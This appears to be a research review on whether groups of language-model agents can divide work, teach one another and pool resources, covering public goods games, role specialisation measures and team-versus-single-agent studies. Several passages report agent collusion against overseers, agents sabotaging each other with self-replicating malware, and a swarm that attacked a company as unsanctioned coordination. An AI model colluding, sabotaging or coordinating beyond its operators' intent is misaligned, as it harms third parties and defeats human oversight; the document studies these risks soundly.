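# Can groups of language-model agents divide work, teach one another and pool resources without collusion or runaway resource seeking?

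## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools and a memory, so that it acts over many steps towards a goal. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into two parts, the model and a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that builds the prompt, passes it to the model, reads the reply and carries out whatever action the reply names, such as searching the web, running a script or editing a file. It then adds the result to the next prompt and starts again, without a person stepping in.

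An agent group is several agents that can affect one another. They may send messages, edit the same files, read notes left by another agent, or share a budget of computing time or money, so that what one agent spends is unavailable to the others. A swarm is a large group, from dozens to thousands of agents, with no fixed chain of command. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for running a group: parts of a job have to happen separately and at the same time, the whole job is too complex for one agent, or the operator wants the other agents to carry on if one fails.

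Operators want a group of language-model agents to split up work, teach one another what they learn and share what they have. The question is whether the agents can do this while staying on task, without making private deals with one another or seeking more and more servers, money or passwords.

### Copies and short memories

A group of agents is less like an office than words such as "work" and "teach" suggest, because software is easy to copy. Hammond and colleagues point out that this allows the huge cost of training a model to be spread over millions of running instances. An operator who wants another worker can simply start one, and if a worker is lost, the group loses only the information that was stored in its memory and nowhere else.

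Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when one copy of a model misbehaves in some situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to misbehave too, so ten copies checking one another offer less protection than ten different people would. But copies may also find it easier to cooperate. Some decision theorists hold that an agent facing a near-twin should cooperate, even if the two never meet again, because the twin will probably make the same choice. The same reasoning would also support cooperation between two copies to fix a price.

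A model retains nothing from one call to the next except what the harness puts back into the prompt. In one experiment in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each agent could see the last five rounds of its own history, but the program reshuffled the agents' identifiers every round, so no agent could build a reputation or hold a grudge against a particular neighbour. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that what an agent does depends on its memory, tools, setting and peers as well as on the model inside it. Results about "GPT-4o agents" are therefore results about GPT-4o in a particular harness.

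### What the words mean

Division of labour means that different agents repeatedly do different parts of the work, whether somebody assigned the parts or the agents settled into them. Three coding agents that each take whatever file looks unfinished are not dividing labour in this sense, but they begin to if one of them ends up writing the tests every time. Role lock-in is the degree to which agents keep the same roles from one round to the next.

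Mentorship means that one agent spends its own effort to make another more capable on later tasks. Answering another agent's question counts only if the answer helps that agent do better next time. A cooperative is a group that pools resources, shares the proceeds and helps set its own rules.

Collusion is coordination among some agents that serves them at the expense of the task, the rules or third parties. It is tacit when the agents coordinate without any message or agreement, by reading and responding to one another's actions. Resource seeking means gaining computing power, money, access or control beyond what the current step of the task needs. It becomes runaway when the agent uses what it gained to gain more and no limit stops it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is resource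 seeking, and it inconveniences other diners, but it isn't runaway because a restaurant booking doesn't help the assistant get more bookings.

To count as stable, an arrangement must last over many rounds, survive the loss of members, and hold when some agent could gain by breaking it. Meeting the first two conditions doesn't establish the third. For example, a team can last indefinitely if its harness assigns the same roles every morning and its operator replaces any agents that are lost, but this doesn't show what an agent would do if it could finish its own part faster by spoiling another's.

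### The public goods game

Economists have a standard way of studying temptation, the public goods game. Each of *N* players starts a round with an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α, larger than 1 but smaller than *N*, and divides the result equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Player *i* ends the round with

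$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

where the first term is what the player kept and the second its share of the pot. Take five agents with 10 units each and a pot that doubles. If all contribute everything, the pot grows from 50 to 100 and each agent ends with 20. If one holds back, the pot grows from 40 to 80, everybody receives 16, and the one that held back has its own 10 besides, which makes 26. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10.

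| Agents contributing | Each contributor ends with | Each agent holding back ends with | Group total | Short of the best total by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | – | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 26 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The last column is the group's regret, which is how far its result fell short of the best it could have reached. Each agent that stops contributing lowers the group's total by 10 units but raises its own payoff by 6, whatever the others do, because an agent gets back only two fifths of each unit it puts in the pot. In a single round, agents that care only about their own payoff therefore contribute nothing. Cooperation can still survive a few free riders. With three contributors left, each gets 12 units, which is more than the 10 it would get if nobody contributed. With two left, each gets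 8 and would have done better to keep its money.

The incentives change if the five agents expect to play again. Suppose each contributes only as long as everyone else has. An agent that holds back today gains 6, but from the next round on nobody contributes, and it earns 10 a round instead of 20. If each round has a chance δ of being followed by another, the expected later loss is 10δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 6 when δ is above 3/8. So even quite impatient agents can have a selfish reason to contribute, provided they notice a defection, remember it, and expect more rounds. They also need the right expectations about how the others will behave. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, gives tit-for-tat, where each player copies the other's last move, as an example of a self-sustaining norm.

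A known last round can undermine this cooperation. Players in the last round have no future cooperation to lose, so everyone holds back. That leaves nothing to protect in the round before, so everyone holds back there too. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, extends this argument back to the first round, with a qualification that matters for language models. Although refusing to cooperate is the best reply to any opponent in a single round, always refusing is not the best reply to every possible opponent in the repeated game. The prediction that cooperation fails therefore depends on players expecting each other to reason all the way back from the last round.

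Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Five agents that never contribute are also in equilibrium, since none can gain by contributing alone. Only an experiment can show which outcome real agents reach. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran groups of seven for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens a round and a factor of 1.6. Each round, agents chose between a club whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a club without that power. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the human experiment on which the study was based. Agents running o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, gave 5.4, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. Both models are old, so the figures are no guide to how current ones would behave. But both played under the same rules, so the payoffs alone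 cannot explain the difference between them.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of agent groups by the agents' goals and by whether the agents are meant to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but cannot fit their actions together. In a small experiment from the same report, researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling to the left. Either rule works if both drivers follow it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

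They use "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some without being worse for others, which covers more than fighting. The bottom row of the table above counts as conflict because all five agents could have had 20. Agents do also fight. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude agents convert one shared codebase into different programming languages, and they went as far as sabotaging each other with self-replicating malware.

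Collusion is cooperation that somebody has good reason not to want. Hammond and colleagues include both the classic case of sellers who cooperate when they should compete and the case of agents that share a goal that is bad for the people they work for. They doubt that the traditional distinction between explicit and tacit collusion will remain useful for AI. Two agents can coordinate because they exchanged a message or because they had the same training, and in the second case an investigator would have no message to find.

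They expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not say the same of conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' aims work against the desired outcome, and more capable agents may pursue those aims more effectively.

The central difficulty is that the same table can describe a well-run cooperative or a cartel. Suppose its five agents are sellers. "Contributing" now means keeping one's price high instead of undercutting the others, and customers pay for the gain from joint restraint. The numbers can stay the same, and so can the reasoning about repetition, since a seller that undercuts today loses tomorrow's high prices. The table doesn't show the harm to customers because it leaves them out. Cooperatives and cartels also both depend on agents communicating, trusting one another, remembering who kept a promise and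 holding a common aim. They differ in whom the coordination serves, and an observer who watches only the agents will miss that difference.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives human examples of the same thing, such as students sharing answers in an exam, but it hypothesizes that large and widespread gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. Part of the argument is that gains in the ability to coerce others tend to cancel out when everybody has them, whereas gains in cooperation add up. That may be right for a society, but it is less reassuring for an operator with a thousand agents, because the skill is spreading among the agents and not to the operator. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a test of cooperation between language models, conceded that it was unclear how to make models able to cooperate without also enabling them to collude against human overseers. Anderson,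 writing in August 2026, still treats the tension as unresolved, because agents that defer readily to their team may follow it off the task, while agents made resistant to bad influence may be harder to correct.

### Where the evidence comes from

The available evidence is rougher than the ideal experiment, in which a group of agents would work on a real task for a very long time. Researchers would remove members at random, offer the group tempting side deals, and keep a full record of who gained. They would also compare the group with a matching one that could not communicate.

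Games like the one above allow exact comparisons, but they are short and artificial. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used three agents and ten rounds, told the agents in advance that there would be ten, and repeated each condition ten times. When players know which round is the last, strict game theory predicts that they will contribute nothing from the start, so any contributions must have another cause, perhaps habits picked up in training. Zhang and colleagues review studies in which the context supplied by the prompt also changed models' strategic choices, to a degree that differed between models. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game's parameters and tried a story-like prompt on two of their models, the contrast between cooperation and defection largely held. Their prompts deliberately left out any goal, so an agent that contributed little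 may have been greedy, or may just have guessed that it was supposed to maximise its own tokens. They also ran two of the nine model settings only once each, because they lacked the money for more.

Simulated societies run longer and look more like life. In one, agents in a virtual village developed routines, talked and organised a Valentine's Day party. The worry is that such agents are role-playing. A model trained on many stories about villages can produce a plausible villager, so it is hard to tell whether a norm in the simulation came from the agents' dealings with one another or from the stories. *Welfare Diplomacy* raises the related concern that systems tuned to any benchmark may look more cooperative on it than they are in use.

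Engineered teams do real work, such as writing software, and someone can check the quality of the result. But an engineer has usually fixed the roles, the channels and the order of turns beforehand, so a team's success is evidence about the engineer's design and gives little evidence about whether the agents would keep to it if they had a choice. Success also doesn't show that using a group was worthwhile unless the team is compared with a single agent given the same job and budget.

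Incidents are the only evidence in which agents did something consequential that nobody had asked for. The best known is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. It was a case of unsanctioned coordination, in which agents work together where their operators meant them to work separately. It was not an experiment, so there is no comparison group. The conditions were also unusual. As Anderson notes, OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the evaluations involved and was using models that refused fewer requests about hacking, and it was still unclear in late August how much safety training the models had received. Incidents become public because something went wrong, so they show what agent groups can do but almost nothing about how often they do it.

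## How agents come to divide work, and whether the roles last

Agents can come to divide work because a designer writes roles into their prompts, or because each agent settles into a role based on what it happened to do earlier. Many systems combine the two.

### Roles that a designer assigns

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied a familiar three-agent design. A Planner breaks a problem into steps, an Executor carries them out and a Reviewer criticises the result. The same language model plays all three roles. A few sentences in its prompt make one copy the Planner. They set out what it must do and what it must not do, such as state a final answer. The harness calls the three agents in a fixed order and shows each one the messages so far.

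This arrangement doesn't force the model to follow its instructions. A Planner can solve the whole problem itself, even though the designer's diagram shows a division of labour.

A designer can enforce roles more strictly by building them into the interface. In one version of the experiment, the Planner had to fill in a form that had no field for an answer, and the Executor saw only the form. The Planner then never stated a final answer in the first cycle, though it could still do the calculations. Another model judged a sample of these cycles against a fixed rubric and found no real division of labour in 7 to 19% of them. The forms also left more runs unfinished. The harness rejected malformed output and prompted for it again, and 8 to 17% of runs used up their retries and never finished, compared with at most 2.5% under any other arrangement. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points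 for one of the three models and did not change detectably for the other two.

### Roles that grow out of early success

Agents can fall into different roles by chance. Suppose two identical agents can both write software tests, and the harness assigns each new testing job at random, with each agent's chance proportional to its recorded successes. Both start with one success and always do the job well. Whichever gets the first job then has two successes to the other's one, and so a two-in-three chance of getting the next. If it gets that one too, its chance rises to three in four. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The agents' shares of the work eventually settle, but at levels that depend on chance. Before the first job is assigned, either agent is as likely to end up with about 95% of the work as with about 50%.

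Two agents that are equally good at everything can still settle into lasting specialties. Specializing becomes useful when an agent improves with practice, which requires the harness to carry something over from one job to the next, such as notes or a working script. Someone also has to keep track of which agent did what. The agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment could not do this because their identifiers kept changing.

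Virtual money can serve as a record of which agents have been useful. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes Economy of Minds, a system that Zhenting Qi, Yilun Du and their collaborators built at Harvard. At each stage of a task, every agent estimates whether it is suited to take the next step and bids virtual money for the chance. Agents that help finish the task earn money, which gives them more chances to act. Agents that keep taking useless steps lose money, and the system may eventually remove them.

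The researchers tried this with 10 to 17 agents. A group built on the model Llama 3.1 solved 15.9% of a set of mathematics problems at first and 57% after working through practice problems. A single agent with the same model scored 51.9%. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction, so the number of agents alone doesn't explain the gain.

However, the designers had largely defined the agents' roles through prompts, so the roles did not emerge entirely on their own. The market selected among these ready-made specialists and decided when each should act. The group went from performing far worse than the single agent to slightly better, so most of its improvement was catching up. The market may have helped mainly by keeping the wrong agents from acting.

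### Putting a number on specialisation

To compare groups, researchers need a measure of how much the agents' work differs. One such measure starts from each agent's task shares, meaning the fraction of its actions that goes to each kind of task. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of two agents, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

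Here *H* is the entropy, the uncertainty in bits about which kind of task comes next. The first term is the uncertainty when you don't know which of the two agents is acting, and the second is the average uncertainty when you do. The difference is how much you learn about the task, on average, from knowing which agent is acting.

If one agent spends 90% of its time coding and 10% testing, and another does the reverse, their average is half coding and half testing, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each agent's own split has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The index is the difference, 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. It ranges from 0 for two agents with identical shares to 1 for two agents that never do the same kind of task.

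Akin, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Socialized Learning and Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, applied this index to pairs of agents assembling machines in a simulated workshop. A Planner saw the full blueprint, and a Builder saw a damaged copy. The researchers trained some pairs only on the team's reward. In other pairs, the agents also learned by imitating each other's successful actions, and training reinforced messages that led the partner to do something useful. The pairs with this social learning reached an index of about 0.85, compared with about 0.6 for the others. They also completed more assemblies, with a rate of 94.3% on the complex task compared with 65.7%.

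However, the workshop's rules had already assigned the roles by preventing the Planner from picking anything up, so even an untrained pair is partly specialised. If the Planner only talks and neither agent ever waits, an index of 0.6 means the Builder spends roughly 80% of its actions handling parts, and 0.85 means about 95%. Under those assumptions, the Builder mostly learned to talk less. The paper also oddly attributes part of the benefit to a Builder's grip that its partner can copy, although the partner in this task is a Planner, which has no use for a grip. The work is a preprint, and its numbers deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

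The index can mislead even when nobody has assigned a role, because identical agents can choose different jobs by chance. If two such agents each do one job and flip a coin to choose between coding and testing, they will choose differently half the time and score 1, and 0 otherwise. Their average score is therefore 0.5, almost as high as that of the two specialists above. This effect fades over hundreds of jobs, but agent experiments are often short.

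A high score also doesn't show whether the roles fit together. If a project needs code and tests, a programmer paired with an agent that only reformats the documentation will score as high as a programmer paired with a tester. The score also depends on the period over which it is averaged. If two agents swap jobs every day, they will appear perfectly specialised on any one day but identical over a month.

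### Telling useful differences from accidental ones

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for a way to distinguish agents that take complementary roles from agents that merely behave differently. He had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a game in which each agent guesses a whole number and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

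Identical agents do badly when their numbers must add up to a target. If all ten name the same whole number, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can never hit a target of 303. If they all respond to "too high" in the same way, the total swings from one side of the target to the other, so some agents have to keep their numbers while others change theirs.

Riedl gave the groups three kinds of instructions, with 200 groups for each. The first kind contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Agents cited their personas, and one justified its opening guess partly by its persona's experience of corralling cattle.

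The record of a game is a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. To find out what produced a pattern in the table, Riedl compared it with scrambled copies, which serve as a null model that shows what the data would look like without the supposed cause. One method shuffles the guesses within each row. This keeps the round's total but moves guesses between agents, so individual agents' habits disappear. Another method shifts the columns up or down by different amounts. Each agent keeps its habits, but its moves no longer line up with the others' moves. A drop in a score after shuffling within rows means the score depended on stable identities, and a drop after shifting the columns means it depended on how the agents' moves fitted together.

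The scores themselves come from information theory. For two agents *i* and *j*, Riedl split what their present guesses reveal about their joint next move *T* into four parts:

$$I(X_i, X_j; T) = U_i + U_j + R + S$$

*U* is what only one of the agents reveals, *R* (redundancy) is what either would reveal alone, and *S* (synergy) is what only the two together reveal. Parity is an example of synergy, because knowing that one of two numbers is odd gives you no information about whether their sum is odd until you also know whether the other is odd. Another test measured how well three agents' current guesses predicted the whole group's next error, which links the coordination to the goal.

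Groups in all three conditions showed some synergy. Riedl attributes the differences between agents in the groups with only the rules to noise and drift. Personas made the differences stable. The three-agent test showed that agents' behaviour predicted the group's error only when a sentence in the prompt also told them to think about the others. Riedl interprets this as a sign that their differences served the common goal.

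The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, though groups with more of both did better. The evidence for synergy also depends on pooling results across groups. On one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce. The pooled evidence was very strong, but this test cannot establish whether a particular team had real roles. Four other models gave similar results, with exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, mostly failed to break out of the swings. Agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length, sometimes deliberated endlessly as they tried to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback.

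### A simulated village where roles locked in

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied emergent roles by simulating a rural society of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Twelve of the agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no relatives. The agents needed three goods and were not assigned jobs. In each round they formed communities, talked and suggested work plans to one another, and then each agent decided how to split its own labour. The simulation pooled what each community had made and shared it out according to the members' preferences. Between rounds, the agents updated their feelings, moral judgements and trust towards the others.

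The researchers ran this five times with equal starting skills and five times with complementary ones, where each group of six agents started out better at a different good. Role lock-in, which has a maximum of 1, levelled off at 0.972 with equal skills. With complementary skills it rose to 0.985, and did so sooner.

Much of this follows from two equations in the simulation. If an agent has skill *s* in a good and spends a fraction *ℓ* of the round on it, then its output *y* and its later skill are

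$$y_t = \ell_t \ln(1 + s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + \ell_t$$

An agent that starts with equal skills has a skill of 2 in each of the three goods. If it spends a whole round on the first good, it makes ln 3, or about 1.10 units. After 30 such rounds, its skill in that good is 32 and a round's work yields about 3.50 units, while a round spent on either of the other two would still yield 1.10. Because the setup makes output rise with practice, any agent that notices its own skills has a reason to keep making the same good.

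The measure of lock-in is a more serious problem, because it can give the highest score to an agent with no specialty. One part of the paper defines lock-in as the cosine similarity between an agent's labour and its skills, which equals 1 whenever the two lists of numbers have the same proportions. An agent that works only on the first good scores 0.577 at the start and 0.996 after 30 rounds, as its skills come to match its labour. But an agent that divides its time equally among three goods, with equal skills in each, scores exactly 1 in every round. Scores in the complementary condition also start higher, because a specialist with starting skills of 4, 1 and 1 already scores 0.943.

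Elsewhere the paper defines lock-in as the similarity between an agent's skills and its consumption preferences. By that definition, a household that makes for itself exactly what it wants to consume would score 1, even though it divides no labour with other households. Under either definition, a value of 0.972 is compatible with strong specialisation but doesn't demonstrate it.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the agents' elaborate psychology caused the lock-in. When they removed the modules for emotion, ethics and social identity, lock-in was 0.979, compared with 0.971 for the full version. They conclude that stable specialisation comes largely from the language model itself. But the stripped-down agents still had the same learning rule, so the comparison cannot separate the model's contribution from the rule's. A run in which skills never grew would separate the two. The replication with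 other models also calls for caution, because the paper's comparison lists identical values for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on several measures, to three decimal places, which two different models are unlikely to produce.

### What roles changed in a working team

Yang and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by removing the roles and keeping everything else as similar as they could. Their teams worked on competition mathematics problems, and two of the three models were also tested on college science problems. Each team had at most six cycles, each consisting of one pass through Planner, Executor and Reviewer. If the Reviewer approved the answer, the harness submitted it to an evaluator that had the solution, which returned either a pass or a fail with a hint. If the Reviewer did not approve it, the team went on to the next cycle without outside feedback.

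In the version without roles, all three agents received the same prompt, which told each that it was one of three agents working together on the problem. They largely stopped dividing the work. For every model, all three agents gave their own final answer in at least 84.6% of first cycles, compared with at most 12.0% with roles. This was mostly because the Planner now solved the problem itself, and the Executor then repeated the same calculations. Part of the increase reflects the new prompt, which asked every agent for its current answer.

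Working without specialist roles did not harm the accuracy of the first answer. Accuracy was the same with and without roles for gemma-4, about the same for Llama-3.3, and five percentage points higher without roles for gpt-oss. That makes sense when the same model plays every role, because a Planner that solves the problem has no knowledge that the Executor lacks.

What the roles did change was how teams dealt with a wrong first answer. The results for gemma-4 on 1,600 mathematics problems show it most clearly:

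| | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| First cycles in which all three agents give a final answer | 0% | 97% |
| First answers that are correct | about 80% | about 80% |
| Submissions per problem after a wrong first answer or none | 1.27 | 3.20 |
| Wrong first answers later corrected | 22% | 61% |
| Problems correct at the end | 84.6% | 92.1% |

The submission counts cover every problem that a team initially got wrong and include the first attempt. In the team with roles, the Reviewer never approved anything on 84 of the 316 problems that the team initially got wrong, so the team got no feedback from the evaluator on those problems. The prompt told the Reviewer not to approve right after a fail, but that rule applied to only 19% of its refusals. In later cycles where it was free to approve, it still declined 75% of the time, while the third agent in the team without roles declined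 4% of the time. The Reviewer probably declined more often because it was told to look for faults.

Yang and colleagues then kept the same role prompts but had the harness submit an answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer said. On a subset of 400 problems, the share of wrong first answers that the team corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. They ran this test only once, with one model, but it is the best evidence that the Reviewer's veto limited the team's corrections more than the separation of tasks did.

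A cautious Reviewer with a veto could be worth having if each check meant an expensive laboratory test or an irreversible change to a customer's data. This evaluator was free to use and always right, which favours frequent checking. Either way, a role prompt gave one agent control over what the whole team could learn, and a designer who looked only at the division of tasks would have missed that.

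### Whether the roles last

Most of these experiments were short. Yang and colleagues' teams ran for six cycles, and the harness repeated the role instructions at every call, so the roles had little chance to drift. Ji and colleagues' village lasted 30 rounds. Riedl's games ended as soon as a group hit its target.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran for much longer but followed individual agents more than a team. Six agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, each with its own memory and a monthly budget, and an agent that ran out of budget was treated as dead. The researchers report that the agents developed into distinct individuals and formed a social structure, but the agents had no common job to divide. The researchers also repaired failures and added tools during the run, often at the agents' request, so it is unclear how much of the persistence was the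 agents' own.

One episode shows how an agent's identity can persist in text. The first agent initially woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. Each time, a model with no memory read its predecessor's diary. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name sami and rewrote the file that describes it, including a greeting to the next self to wake up. A role that lasts for weeks would also have to persist as text that each new call reads and may rewrite.

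When an agent is removed, a new copy can take over its assigned role at once. But an emergent role may be recorded only in that agent's notes. If the notes are lost, the other agents have to notice that, for example, nobody is testing any more, and find a new tester. Ji and colleagues kept the same 18 agents in their village throughout, so they did not test this kind of loss. Economy of Minds removes only the agents that lose money. Removing the richest agent would be a harder test of whether the others can fill a gap.

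Lasting roles can also be a drawback when the task changes. Under Ji and colleagues' learning rule, an agent that has made only the first good for 30 rounds would lose more than two thirds of its output if the village needed the second good, and it would take another 30 rounds to catch up. Switching should be easier for real language-model agents, since a new prompt can turn a tester into a planner. In Akin and colleagues' workshop, a part sometimes vanished during assembly and the pair had to improvise with substitutes. Pairs with social learning finished 71.6% of these tasks, compared with 28.3% for pairs without it. But the pairs changed only their plans, and the Planner and Builder kept their roles.

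There is less evidence on whether agents keep to a role when it stops benefiting them. Ji and colleagues compared agents with close and distant ties after rounds that had gone badly for them, and argue that close ties kept agents working at what their community needed. Their comparison of models supports this only for GPT-4o-mini, where the difference was 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale with a maximum of 1. For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, the difference was absent or reversed.

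## When a group that divides its work does better than agents working alone

Dividing a job among agents helps only if working in parallel saves more time than the agents lose to coordination. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and nine of those hours can be split into independent parts. Nine agents could do those parts in one hour and finish the whole job in two. If only five of the ten hours can be split up, no number of agents will finish in less than five. The agents also have to read one another's messages, and they lose time when two of them do the same part or make changes that clash. The number of pairs that might need to talk grows from 45 with ten agents to 4,950 with 100.

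### Tasks that come apart and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs. In the other three, they took work from an orchestrator, debated among themselves, or did both.

Dividing the work helped most in financial analysis, where single agents scored 34.9% on average and teams with an orchestrator scored 63.1%. One agent could read a company's filings while another searched the news and a third looked at the company's operations, and none of them had to wait for the others.

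Teams did much worse than single agents at planning how to craft objects in Minecraft. Single agents scored 56.8%, and the four kinds of team scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team put one agent on the recipe and another on the inventory. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

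Across the six sets of tasks, using a team tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, presumably because there was less left to gain. This result held up best in the statistical checks, but it has exceptions. For example, debating teams raised the score on a set of office tasks from 62.9% to 66.4%.

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for a team with an orchestrator and 44.3 for a team that also let its members talk directly. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns *T* to the number of agents *n* as

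$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

so doubling a large team would more than triple its turns. They say that teams and single agents had equal budgets of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. But their figures for success per thousand tokens imply that teams with an orchestrator used about three times as many tokens as single agents. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore have come from extra computing. The models date from 2025, and two of the six sets had only 20 tasks each.

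Using extra tokens can be worthwhile if the job is urgent. In *RoboTeam* (2026), a test in which agents control many robot arms, a single agent and three kinds of team completed about the same number of tasks, but the teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast on the median task. With the largest groups of arms, the median task took a single agent 22.0 hours and a hierarchical team 5.5 hours. The hierarchical team exchanged 471 messages on the median task, compared with 184 for a system that created helpers only when there was work to share. The hierarchical team was 1.3 times as fast as that system but used 1.9 times as many tokens.

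### Anthropic's search for software flaws

Looking for security flaws in software is easy to divide, because an agent that misses a flaw in one file doesn't spoil another agent's search. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 45 agents running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had the same prompt and a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic compared this swarm with independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code.

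| | Swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws found in the core directories | about 133 | 21 |
| Core flaws per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The swarm found three times as many flaws per million tokens as the independent agents. However, the independent agents were told to look only in each project's core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside them. Counting only flaws in the core directories, the swarm found about 4.9 per million tokens, which is why Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. The remaining gap is modest, and the independent agents' rate is based on only 21 flaws.

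However, this calculation counts all 27 million of the swarm's tokens toward its core search, including those it used elsewhere. If half of the tokens went to other directories, the swarm's rate in the core would be 9.9 again. The swarm benefited from being free to choose where to look, but independent agents might have too. A third group, free to search anywhere but unable to communicate, would have separated the effect of this freedom from the effect of communication.

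The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic describes them as largely complementary. But the independent agents added only nine flaws to the swarm's total, while the swarm found 254 that they did not. Agents in the swarm also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, although nobody had assigned them roles. A swarm running the model Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

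### Giving both sides the same budget

Several agents can do better than one without cooperating, because the operator can keep the best of their results. *PACE* (2026) points out that comparing a team with one run of a single agent doesn't separate this effect from the effect of coordination. A fair comparison for five communicating agents is the best result from five agents that never communicate, or the result from one agent with five times the budget.

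Some teams lose their advantage under such comparisons. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave a single agent and a team with fixed roles the same number of model calls. The team scored 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team had two to three times as much computing, the two tied.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found a large advantage for teams without roles, whose agents shared a log and a folder. The agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0% of games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching a team would take 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. The gain came from a few games. In one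 of them, no agent finished in 64 solo runs, but teams of five finished in 65% of their runs.

Communication held the team back at first, and agents working separately did better until each had used about 400,000 output tokens. When the researchers split one agent's allowance of moves among a team of five on two games, the team did worse than the single agent. A team needs enough tokens and moves for its members to discover something worth sharing.

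Agents also need a way to tell whether another agent's discovery is an improvement. The games provide this feedback by showing which level a player has reached. On a set of command-line tasks with less reliable feedback, two communicating agents did no better than two working separately.

In another of Park and colleagues' experiments, four agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. One agent found a good design, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes and began shrinking different parts of it. Their final program was 1,957 bytes. The best program from four agents working separately was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461. Here the agents divided the work because they had a shared piece of work and an exact score.

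Several small teams can do better than one large team or the same number of agents working separately. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared ways to organize 100 agents that each work for 12 hours. They tried 100 separate agents and ten teams of ten on 12 tasks, and a single team of 100 on four of those tasks. An automatic scorer picked the best result. The ten small teams beat the separate agents on ten tasks and the large team on all four.

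Their explanation uses the average score μ of one attempt and its standard deviation σ, which measures how much attempts vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of *N* attempts scores on average

$$\mu + a_N\,\sigma, \qquad a_1 = 0,\quad a_{10} \approx 1.54,\quad a_{100} \approx 2.51$$

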